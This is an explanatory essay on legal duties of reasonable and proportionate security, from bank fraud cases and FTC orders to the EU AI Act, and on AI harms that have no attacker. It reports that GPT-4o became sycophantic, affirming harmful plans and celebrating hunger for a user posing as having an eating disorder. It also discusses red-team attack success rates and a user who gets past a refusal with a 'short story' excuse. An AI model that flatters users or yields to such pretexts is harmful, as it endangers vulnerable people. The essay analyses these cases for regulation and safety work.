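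Many earlier FTC settlements used similar language. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* noted that firms bound by those settlements might now wonder whether their orders were enforceable.

### One procedure for every customer

In two disputes between banks and their business customers, courts considered whether security has to fit the customer it protects. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of commercial law adopted by US states, the customer may bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank's security procedure was "commercially reasonable".

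Patco, a small building company in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays, from its own offices, and never paid more than about $37,000 at a time. In May 2009, thieves who had its passwords and the answers to its security questions ordered six transfers totaling $588,851. Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco lost $345,444.

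Ocean Bank's software scored each payment for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The first fraudulent payment scored 790, partly because it came from an unfamiliar device and internet address, but no one at the bank looked at the score or telephoned Patco. The software should have triggered security questions only for unusual payments, but a year earlier the bank had set it to trigger them for every payment above $1. A high score therefore no longer led to any extra check, and Patco's staff typed the answers every time they paid anyone, which gave any spyware on their computers many chances to record them.

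In *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit reversed a judgment in the bank's favour but left open what responsibilities Patco itself might have. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) emphasised that the bank lost even though its login technology fully complied with federal guidance. Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals* (2012) warned that "one-size-fits-all" security would now be suspect. The bank already had the information it needed to treat Patco's payments differently, so doing better might have required little more than a few telephone calls.

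The customer lost the second case. In March 2010, criminals used malware to steal the login details of an employee at Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm that held clients' money, and sent $440,000 abroad. The firm's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment, but Choice declined it in writing, according to Midpage. Lathrop GPM recounts that Choice had also asked whether the bank could block foreign transfers, and the bank had recommended dual control as the solution.

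In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that the bank's security procedures were commercially reasonable and that Choice had to bear the loss, according to Justia's summary. The court rejected the argument by Choice's expert that the bank should have checked the size, type and frequency of every payment for anything unusual, according to LexBlog's *Court Rejects Transactional Analysis as Requirement for Commercially Reasonable Security Procedure* (2014). The court also allowed banks to use one procedure for most customers and depart from it only when necessary, in a passage quoted by The Arizona Banker (2014).

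Bernstein Shur's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) presents the Ocean Bank and BancorpSouth decisions as opposites. They conflict over how closely a bank must monitor individual payments, but the facts also differ. Ocean Bank ignored warnings it had paid for, whereas BancorpSouth offered a suitable safeguard to a business that turned it down despite knowing the danger.

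An AI deployer might try the same defence by offering a safeguard and recording the user's refusal. The defence would be most persuasive between businesses, for example if an employer bought a hiring tool and switched off human review. It would be much weaker if the user were a fourteen-year-old who had dismissed a pop-up, or if the person harmed was never offered the safeguard.

### Who has to prove what

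In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency and published personal data about millions of people. Some of them sued, although the only harm they could cite was the fear that somebody might misuse their data. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate measures.

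Fear that personal data will be misused after a breach can count as damage, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). The court also held, eucrim reports, that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. National courts must examine the measures case by case, but the organisation has to prove that they were appropriate. Victims therefore do not have to find the flaw in a system they have never seen.

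According to Clifford Chance (2023), the judges left organisations some discretion in choosing measures, but national courts must assess those measures against the likelihood and severity of the risks. An expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient as proof.

The burden of proof can decide a close case. In the Eleventh Circuit's hypothetical hearing, two equally qualified experts disagree and the FTC loses because it must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. In a GDPR damages claim, if the judge could not choose between the same two experts, the organisation would lose because it bears the burden of proof, so it would have good reason to keep risk assessments and test results. The two proceedings also differ in that the first concerns penalties for disobeying an order and the second concerns compensation.

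### Comparing one control with another

Hand's formula works best for a precaution that prevents the whole loss. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research group, adapted it to partial precautions in its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). As JD Supra quotes the test, a firm's controls are unreasonable if additional or different ones would burden the firm "and others" by less than they would benefit the people making the claim. HALOCK, a security consultancy, gives the formula:

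B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden, P the probability of harm and H its size. The subscript 1 marks the controls the firm had, and 2 marks the alternative. If the inequality holds, the firm should have adopted the alternative.

Suppose that the clinic's second login step would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that round-the-clock monitoring would then cut it to 0.1 percent:

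| Added control | Added burden per year | Reduction in expected harm per year | Does reasonable security require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login step | £8,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | £25,000 | £8,000 | No |

The £25,000 for monitoring should be compared with the loss it would prevent once the login step is in place, because that step has already removed most of the clinic's original expected loss of £40,000. Whether the clinic needs monitoring also depends on whose data it holds. If it treated sexually transmitted infections and a leak would do £400 of harm to each patient, monitoring would prevent £32,000 of expected harm a year and the clinic would need it.

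The words "and others" mean that the burden on patients counts too. If the login step delayed treatment and cost patients £25,000 a year in time and discomfort, the total burden would be £33,000, and the clinic could reasonably leave the step out.

The Sedona test applies the logic of the Gordon–Loeb model to separate controls instead of a continuous budget. The main difference is that the Sedona formula counts harm to the claimants, so a firm cannot leave its users' losses out of the calculation. The test also makes the parties name a specific alternative control. The experts in the *LabMD* hearing could then have argued about how much that control costs and how much harm it prevents, which is a better question than whether a programme without it is "reasonable". They would still need to estimate both, and courts are not obliged to adopt the test.

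### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC applied this kind of reasoning to an AI deployer in its 2023 complaint against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The Record reported that the company hired two outside firms to build the database of suspects. According to the FTC, the software wrongly matched some customers to people in the database, and employees then accused those customers of wrongdoing.

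The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists the missing safeguards:

- tests of the technology's accuracy
- enforcement of minimum standards for image quality
- reasonable steps to train employees
- checks on whether errors would fall disproportionately on people of a particular race, gender or other group

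The last omission was especially serious because of where Rite Aid used the system. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that about 80 percent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but the FTC alleged that it concentrated the technology in shops with mostly Black, Asian and Latino customers.

Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The order barred it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the order also required comprehensive safeguards for automated systems that use biometric information to track customers or flag them as security risks. Rite Aid had to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control. The five-year ban is easy to enforce, but a duty to have comprehensive safeguards could be too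 vague to enforce, as the *LabMD* order was, unless the details are specific.

The FTC has since retreated from cases about what AI products can do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, but in 2025 it reopened the case and cancelled its order. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) called this the first FTC action to rely expressly on President Trump's AI executive order and action plan when reassessing an earlier case. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found no sign of new cases about product capabilities. By August 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) was describing a "dual approach", in which the FTC still pursues companies that deceive consumers about their AI.

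Cancelling the Rytr order does not settle how the FTC would treat a careless deployer, because Rytr supplied a tool, whereas Rite Aid used one on its own customers. But a policy focused on deception has the awkward result that a firm that fails to test its chatbot may face a case if it promised to test, yet avoid one if it made no promise.

In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) describes plaintiffs turning to negligence law because no comprehensive federal statute covers AI harms. Their claims partly fill that gap. A court may use a firm's own AI policy as evidence of what reasonable care required, so Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells, advises companies to adopt policies that are realistic, vary with risk and match their practice. This advice is sensible, but if courts use policies this way, a firm can incur legal risk by writing down an ambitious safety goal.

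### Flexible standards and fixed rules

"Reasonable security" is a legal standard, as are most duties to take "proportionate" measures. Under a standard such as the duty to drive carefully, a court decides after a crash what the duty required, whereas drivers know in advance what a rule such as a speed limit allows.

Standards can cover circumstances that no legislator foresaw. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, a Senate committee decided against listing unfair practices because businesses could always invent more. Technology creates the same difficulty, since a rule written for tugs in 1920 might have left out radios. Ocean Bank complied with federal guidance on logins but ignored its own fraud warnings. If following that guidance had been a complete defence, Patco could not have claimed the $345,444 from the bank under this part of the commercial code.

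The main argument for rules is that firms can follow them without guessing. A large bank can pay lawyers and security experts to interpret "commercially reasonable". A five-person company may not be able to, so a flexible standard designed to spare small firms can cost them more than a short list of required measures. Uncertainty may also lead cautious firms to buy protection of little value and careless firms to do too little in the hope that a court will excuse them.

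Courts add to the uncertainty because they decide cases separately and slowly. Och expects some judges to treat a user's misuse of an AI system as breaking the chain of responsibility and others to treat it as foreseeable. A case may also be decided years after the events, by a judge used to better technology than the firm had. Hand's evidence from the four other tows was valuable because it showed what others were using at the time, but few cases have such evidence.

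A legislature can combine the two approaches. The Third Circuit noted that the FTC had published a security guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices it later alleged at Wyndham. Such guidance warns firms without promising that following it will always be enough. The Eleventh Circuit pointed out that the FTC can also write binding rules that define specific unfair practices. A regulator that finds a firm careless under a general standard can then order particular measures, which avoids the problem in *LabMD*.

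Rules seem best for safeguards that cost little and are useful almost everywhere. A hotel does not need a cost-benefit analysis before it changes a factory-set password, and a companion app probably does not need one before it shows a crisis hotline to a user who mentions suicide. Human review is harder to prescribe in advance, because its value depends on how many cases the system flags and how often it is wrong. A rule that made banks telephone customers about every payment would have wasted a great deal of time, but a call was easier to justify when Ocean Bank's system gave a payment a risk score of 790 and that customer's scores normally stayed below 215.

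## Whether security reasoning fits harms that have no attacker

Criminals caused the losses at Wyndham, Patco and Choice Escrow. Under threat-proportional reasoning, a firm that fears criminals can ask who they are, what they want and how skilled they are, and set its protection accordingly. But much of the harm that AI deployers cause is non-adversarial, meaning it arises in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the system fail. A triage chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest. A companion app agrees with a lonely user so reliably that the user stops calling friends. A bank's scoring software marks down applicants from one part of town. These cases have no attacker to deter, and several researchers think methods designed for attackers are the wrong ones to use.

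### The objection

Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming people, whereas security engineers try to protect the system from attackers. Khlaaf (2023) uses this difference to argue, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, that threat modelling, in which a team works out how attackers might compromise a system, is poorly suited to finding the harms that an AI system itself causes. A clinic's chatbot could be secure against every plausible attacker and still misread symptoms.

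In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors. It is useless against an attacker who alters the message and recomputes the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. By their definitions, wrong medical advice from a badly trained model is a safety problem, and tricking a model into writing malicious code is a security problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes that Chinese engineers distinguish the two.

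Harm from attacks depends on criminals taking an interest in a firm, but harm from wrong advice grows with the number of people who ask for it, so a popular service can do great harm even if no criminal targets it. Investigators can often date a data theft, whereas emotional dependence has no distinct moment when it occurs, and it may come from the same warmth that made the user choose the app. In a 2025 post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

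Tests borrowed from security can miss harms that have no attacker. In red teaming, testers attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that produce a forbidden reply. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate the prompt collections used in such tests. They concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and who the user is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate measures safety, and cites an earlier review that found red teaming unable to assess the harms AI does in human settings.

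The same advice can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge rated identical replies as less safe when it was given the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user. A list of forbidden outputs cannot catch such advice, because the reply itself contains nothing forbidden.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

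The best-documented example is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

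The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

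A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can change which reply training favours. In an invented example, a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medication. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while an agreeable reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of 30 percent, the candid reply scores higher overall, at 0.75 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the agreeable reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70, and training starts to favour it in every similar conversation.

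OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' comments. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

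An analyst building a threat model would have started by looking for an adversary, but the users who pressed thumbs-up were not trying to corrupt anything, and those who received bad advice had not tricked the model into giving it. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The attack success rate could have stayed at, say, 2 percent before and after the update while the rate of harmful flattery in ordinary conversations rose tenfold.

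The episode is weaker evidence against risk assessment in general. OpenAI already tested answers about suicide and health. It had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. So the company knew about the hazard but had no test for it that could stop a launch. It has since promised to add one and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

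### What the formulas need

Nobody attacked the *Anna C*, so Learned Hand's formula needs no reinterpretation to cover a chatbot that gives bad advice, although P may be much harder to estimate. (The same goes for ALARP.)

Security practice also covers harms that have no attacker. The US standards agency's guide to assessing security risks, NIST SP 800-30, rates attackers by capability, intent and targeting but also covers user error, equipment failure and natural disasters, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-30*. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* also counts accidental and environmental sources among the threats to computer systems. The objection is therefore strongest against threat-proportional reasoning, which is based only on attackers.

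Gordon and Loeb's model does mention attackers, but its algebra contains only probabilities, losses and spending. A clinic could reinterpret the terms as follows:

| Term | For a data theft | For wrong medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss, L | Chance of an attempt × cost of a breach | Number of urgent cases patients describe × cost of an injury |
| Vulnerability, v | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the chatbot wrongly reassures the patient, who then comes to harm |
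| Spending, z | Extra security | Extra testing, filters or human review |
| Effectiveness, *a* | How fast spending reduces successful attacks | How fast spending reduces harmful replies |

Suppose that patients have 200,000 conversations a year with the chatbot and that 1 in 1,000 describes something urgent, which makes 200 urgent cases. If a serious injury costs £500,000, L is £100 million. If the chatbot wrongly reassures 5 percent of these patients, and a tenth of those come to serious harm as a result, v is 0.5 percent. The expected loss, vL, is then £500,000 a year, or one serious injury.

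With the power form of the model and *a* = 0.0001, the clinic should spend about £60,700, the same number as in the earlier example of an attack with an expected loss of $500,000. The formula depends only on vL and *a*, so it gives the same result with or without an attacker. Expected harm falls to about £70,700, or one serious injury every seven years. As before, the clinic will choose this level only if it counts its patients' losses as its own.

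The reinterpretation changes some assumptions. As Choi notes, Gordon and Loeb take the initial vulnerability (v) as given. But OpenAI raised its own v by changing how it trained its model. A rule that only set a safety budget would miss this, because a firm could spend more on safeguards while making its product riskier.

The burden of precautions changes too. Better database security costs money but takes away little that customers enjoy, whereas a less agreeable companion app may be less pleasant to use. Hand's burden, B, should include that loss. If the change costs £20,000 to make and 100,000 users would each pay £1 to keep the old personality, B is £120,000. But users' liking for the old personality may be a symptom of the harm, as a gambler's wish to keep playing can be. OpenAI's user tests measured what people liked in the short term, which is poor evidence of benefit when the danger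 is flattery.

Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence result does not apply to harms without an attacker, because it depends on an attacker who can decide to give up. Patients will keep having heart attacks however much a firm tests its system, so there is no level of spending at which the harm suddenly stops. Faster repair still helps. OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing its update within about five days, just as a firm limits damage by repairing a hijacked system.

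Protecting one house may send a burglar next door, but when one clinic corrects its advice on chest pain, the errors do not move to another clinic. This removes one argument against requiring more protection when there is no attacker. However, someone who wants constant agreement may leave a candid companion app for a flattering one, so a firm that acts alone could lose customers without preventing much harm. This is a reason to apply the same rule to competing apps.

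Harms without attackers are easier to measure in one respect, because a random sample of conversations can show how often they occur in ordinary use. Such a sample is weak evidence of security, since an attacker looks for the unusual prompt that testers missed. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous replies, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may be useful to a small clinic, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 500,000 dangerous replies a week.

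A model's errors are also systematic rather than random. Khlaaf points out that software failures come from the design and can recur whenever the same conditions do. A bad update reaches every user at once, and an error about a symptom affects every patient with that symptom. Gordon and Loeb's risk-neutral model therefore understates the case for caution.

### How carmakers grade hazards

Engineers have graded hazards without attackers for decades. The car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, explains that it combines three ratings:

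| Rating | Severity of the injury (S) | Exposure to the situation (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent the injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
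| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorous the engineering must be. Adding the three ratings reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero for any rating, gives "QM" (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

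Exposure is the probability of being in the dangerous situation, such as driving on ice, not the probability that the part fails. This makes the method attractive for AI, because a deployer can often estimate how many users will describe an emergency before it knows how often the chatbot will respond to one incorrectly.

The same hazard, a chatbot that tells a person with symptoms of a heart attack to rest at home, receives very different grades in different deployments. The ratings here are illustrative:

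| Deployment | S | E | C | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment assistant that patients rarely ask about symptoms | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | QM |
| Daytime triage for patients who would mostly seek help if the pain got worse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Night-time triage for patients who live alone | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Emergency line | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

A proportionate duty should vary in roughly this way, and no step in the grading depends on anyone's motives. Controllability also captures whether the person affected can notice and correct an error, which expected-harm calculations can hide. An adult who gets a strange answer about opening hours can phone the clinic, but a frightened patient at three in the morning may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

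Controllability is also the easiest rating to abuse. If a nurse reads every night-time conversation and calls patients back, the clinic might rate C as 1, which lowers the total to 6 and the grade to QM. A potentially fatal hazard would then get only ordinary quality control, on the optimistic assumption that a tired nurse will catch the errors. The clinic could test that assumption by planting errors in practice conversations and counting how many the nurses catch.

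Van Eikema Hommes found the same weakness in a car example. A driver leaves a motorway on a tightly curved exit with adaptive cruise control on, and the radar fails to slow the car, which hits the vehicle in front. The severity is 3, but low exposure and supposedly easy control reduce the grade to QM. The evidence that drivers could take over so easily was unclear. However, the standard requires engineers to base the final grade on the worst driving situation, so the hazard might receive a higher grade overall.

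Van Eikema Hommes describes severity alone as the most conservative basis for grading when reliable statistics are missing. The aviation software standard DO-178C grades by severity alone because nobody can quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures. For the clinic, however, this would put the appointment assistant in the same class as the emergency line. A better compromise may be to start from severity and let a deployer lower the grade only with test results.

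These judgements seem hard to automate. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine leading language models on car hazards and found that they wrote plausible descriptions but did not grade risk reliably. Controllability was among the main sources of error. The test covered only unintended acceleration and similar faults. Even so, a clinic that asks a chatbot to complete its risk assessment should check the ratings.

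ISO 26262's method is limited for AI deployers because it covers only harm from malfunctions. The first edition and its 2018 successor, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, define a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour, and the 2018 edition expressly excludes how well a system performs when it works normally. A flattering chatbot may be doing what its training rewarded, so the harm it causes may fall outside this definition. The car industry covers this gap with a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with harm from performance limits or foreseeable misuse when nothing has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a component graded QM, the lowest grade under ISO 26262, can still cause such harm, so a low grade does not show that the component is safe.

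ISO 26262 also rates exposure for a single vehicle, not for the whole fleet. Under this method, a chatbot with 200 patients and one with two million would get the same grade, although expected harm might be 10,000 times higher for the second. Regulators who adopted the method for AI would need to add the number of users as a factor.

The hardest problem is deciding what a high grade should require. For conventional software, a higher grade means stricter testing and sometimes mathematical proof that the code behaves correctly. Khlaaf notes that many of these techniques do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is also difficult when failures are new and hard to quantify. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system may operate and assessing the risks within them. The clinic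 might limit its chatbot to adults with minor ailments and pass everyone else to a nurse. Safety is easier to test within those limits than across medical advice in general.

### Rights that resist pricing

Suppose a bank's scoring software treats 1,000 applicants worse because of their ethnic origin. Each loses £200, and correcting the fault would cost £300,000. The total harm is £200,000, so the bank would not be negligent under Hand's formula. It would generally still be liable under European equality law, because saving money is no defence to direct racial discrimination. The £200 does not measure the applicants' complaint that the bank treated them as inferior.

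The core of the rights-based critique of risk regulation is that an expected-harm calculation can let a small saving for many customers outweigh a serious wrong to a few, which rights are meant to prevent. The EU AI Act reflects both views. It bans certain practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, even if the benefits exceed the harm. But for high-risk systems, it places fundamental rights in the same risk-management process as health and safety. Providers must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the Act gives no figure for how much discrimination or loss of privacy to accept.

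Rights do not remove the need for proportionality. A bank still has to decide how hard to look for discrimination. It needs about 1,600 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 50 and 55 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a gap of two percentage points takes nearly 10,000 from each group. A small lender may never have that many, so a legislator has to decide whether such a lender must pool data with others, use a vendor's tests or stop using the software.

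Many rights also allow justified exceptions. European law may permit a neutral lending rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. This is close to the EU proportionality test and differs from comparing two sums of money. A sensible approach is to rule out the options that violate a right and use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the rest. The bank in the example would have to correct or withdraw its software, but could still choose the cheapest effective correction.

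### Slow harm and uncertain causes

Some harms are hard to put into any formula because nobody can see them happen. No single conversation makes a user dependent on a companion app, and the user may be happy with each one. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test of one reply would miss the harm, and so would a week-long trial if dependence takes six months to develop.

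The cause of even a severe injury can be uncertain. After a hack, investigators can look for the intruder's traces, but a chatbot user who harms himself may already have been ill, and the app may have made his condition worse, better or no different. Suppose that 20 of a companion app's 100,000 users would need hospital treatment for self-harm each year without the app, and that the app raises the number to 25. A figure of 20 commonly varies by four or five in either direction by chance alone, so the firm's records would probably not reveal the effect. With ten million users, the same rates would give 2,500 cases instead of 2,000, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

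A large firm could therefore detect harm that a small firm causes without knowing it. The large firm would also need a suitable comparison, since people who choose companion apps may already be lonelier than others. It could release a change to randomly chosen users and follow them for months, but that is hard to defend ethically if the firm already suspects the change is dangerous.

Compensation can also fail in this example. The app causes 5 of the 25 cases, so on the statistics alone there is a 20 percent chance that it caused any particular one. A court that requires each claimant to show that the app was more likely than not the cause could reject all 25 claims. The firm would pay nothing, and its private L would be close to zero. Slow and uncertain harms therefore weaken the case for calculating the ideal amount of protection but strengthen the case for requiring some protection in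 advance, especially where it is cheap. They are also a reason to require firms to keep records and share data with researchers, because P will otherwise remain a guess.

### Users who get round the filter

The distinction between safety and security is hard to apply when a user in distress deliberately evades a safeguard. Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a companion app about overdoses, is refused, and then says the question is for a short story. Lin and colleagues classify deliberate exploitation as a security matter, but here the supposed attacker is also the person who may be hurt.

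Security methods can reveal that the short-story excuse works, and testers should try it, but these methods are a poor guide to how the app should respond. A bank's security has succeeded if a thief gives up, whereas a distressed teenager who gives up on an app may turn to a less careful one or talk to nobody. Locking her account would stop the evasion but might put her in more danger.

Khlaaf treats a threat as one type of hazard, which gives deployers a way to handle both kinds of problem. The deployer starts with the injury it wants to prevent and lists the routes to it. For the companion app, these include an innocent question that gets a bad answer, a distressed user who evades the filter, and a stranger who tampers with the system. Attackers' skills and motives then matter for the last route but do not determine the budget for the others.

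The routes still need separate tests because a safeguard against one can make another worse. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model aggressively against attacks may reduce its accuracy for ordinary users. A filter that blocks every mention of an overdose would stop the teenager's short-story excuse, but it would also block a father who thinks his toddler has swallowed some tablets.

The app can keep refusing dangerous details and treat the attempted evasion as a reason to offer help. Suppose that 1 in 50 users who give the short-story excuse is in danger. Showing all 50 a crisis line would give 49 of them a message they do not need, which takes a few seconds to read. Calling the police to all 50 homes would seriously intrude on 49 households and could frighten the fiftieth user out of asking for help again. A trained person who reads the conversation before deciding whether to do more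 could reduce both kinds of error, but only if the firm has someone available that night.

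## How risk tiers are assigned and what each requires

Legislators who want stricter duties for more dangerous systems usually define a few risk tiers and attach a fixed set of obligations to each, rather than asking every firm to estimate expected harm. Some laws classify uses of AI, while others classify individual decisions or the models themselves, so the same product can be in a high tier under one law and outside the scope of another.

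To illustrate the differences, suppose an employer uses software to screen 5,000 job applications a year. The software scores each CV from 0 to 100, recruiters read the 500 highest-scoring CVs, and the other 4,500 applicants get a rejection email. The employer bought the software from a vendor, so the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### The EU's four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the Act's risk tiers as a pyramid. The top tier bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people, took effect in December 2026. The second tier covers high-risk systems, which are legal if they meet detailed requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be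 able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The bottom tier covers everything else, including spam filters and most video games, and carries almost no duties under the Act.

An AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A clinic's triage chatbot might qualify under either article, as a medical device or as an emergency triage system. The Annex III list also includes a bank's credit scoring of individuals and software that filters job applications.

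Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. It does not require an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change the purpose, so the employer cannot take its CV scorer off the high-risk list by promising that recruiters will check the scores. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt.

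### The exception for minor tasks

Some software on the list does nothing dangerous. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt a listed system if it is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
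- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The exception is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The European Commission gives many examples from recruitment:

| Software | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates or labels them "high fit" | High-risk | Recruiters use the output as a main basis for shortlisting |
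| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Checks a lawyer's registration with the bar | Exempt | The answer is a factual yes or no |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter chose | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
| Chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | The choice affects who can get the job |
| Audits past hiring using anonymised data | Exempt | The people have already made their decisions |
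| Looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Not on the list | The applicant controls it, outside the selection process |

The employer's tool is in the first row. Its vendor could not change that by splitting it into separate modules for extracting facts from CVs, comparing them with the job and sorting the results, because the Commission would treat the modules as one system. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the same approach applies to AI agents, whose individual steps may look harmless.

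The exception is fairly crude, although the Commission describes it as a source of "case-specific proportionality". It exempts any system that meets one of the four conditions and does not profile anyone, even if some risk remains. If a system meets none of the conditions, it is high-risk even if its provider can show that it has never harmed anybody. The draft rules out any separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. This makes classification quicker and more predictable, but it also means that some systems are misclassified.

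### Where chatbots fall

Companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list. The European Commission accepts that one could become high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or face on a video call. Inferring emotions from the words a user types does not count, because typed words are not biometric data. A companion app that hears sadness in a teenager's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that reads the same sadness in her messages would normally have only transparency duties. The text version is not obviously safer. (The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to both.)

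Transparency duties have applied since August 2026. Paul, Weiss reports that, under the Commission's separate guidelines on these duties, a notice placed only in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. Reminders may help a user who has begun to think of the chatbot as a person, but they do not correct bad advice about an overdose.

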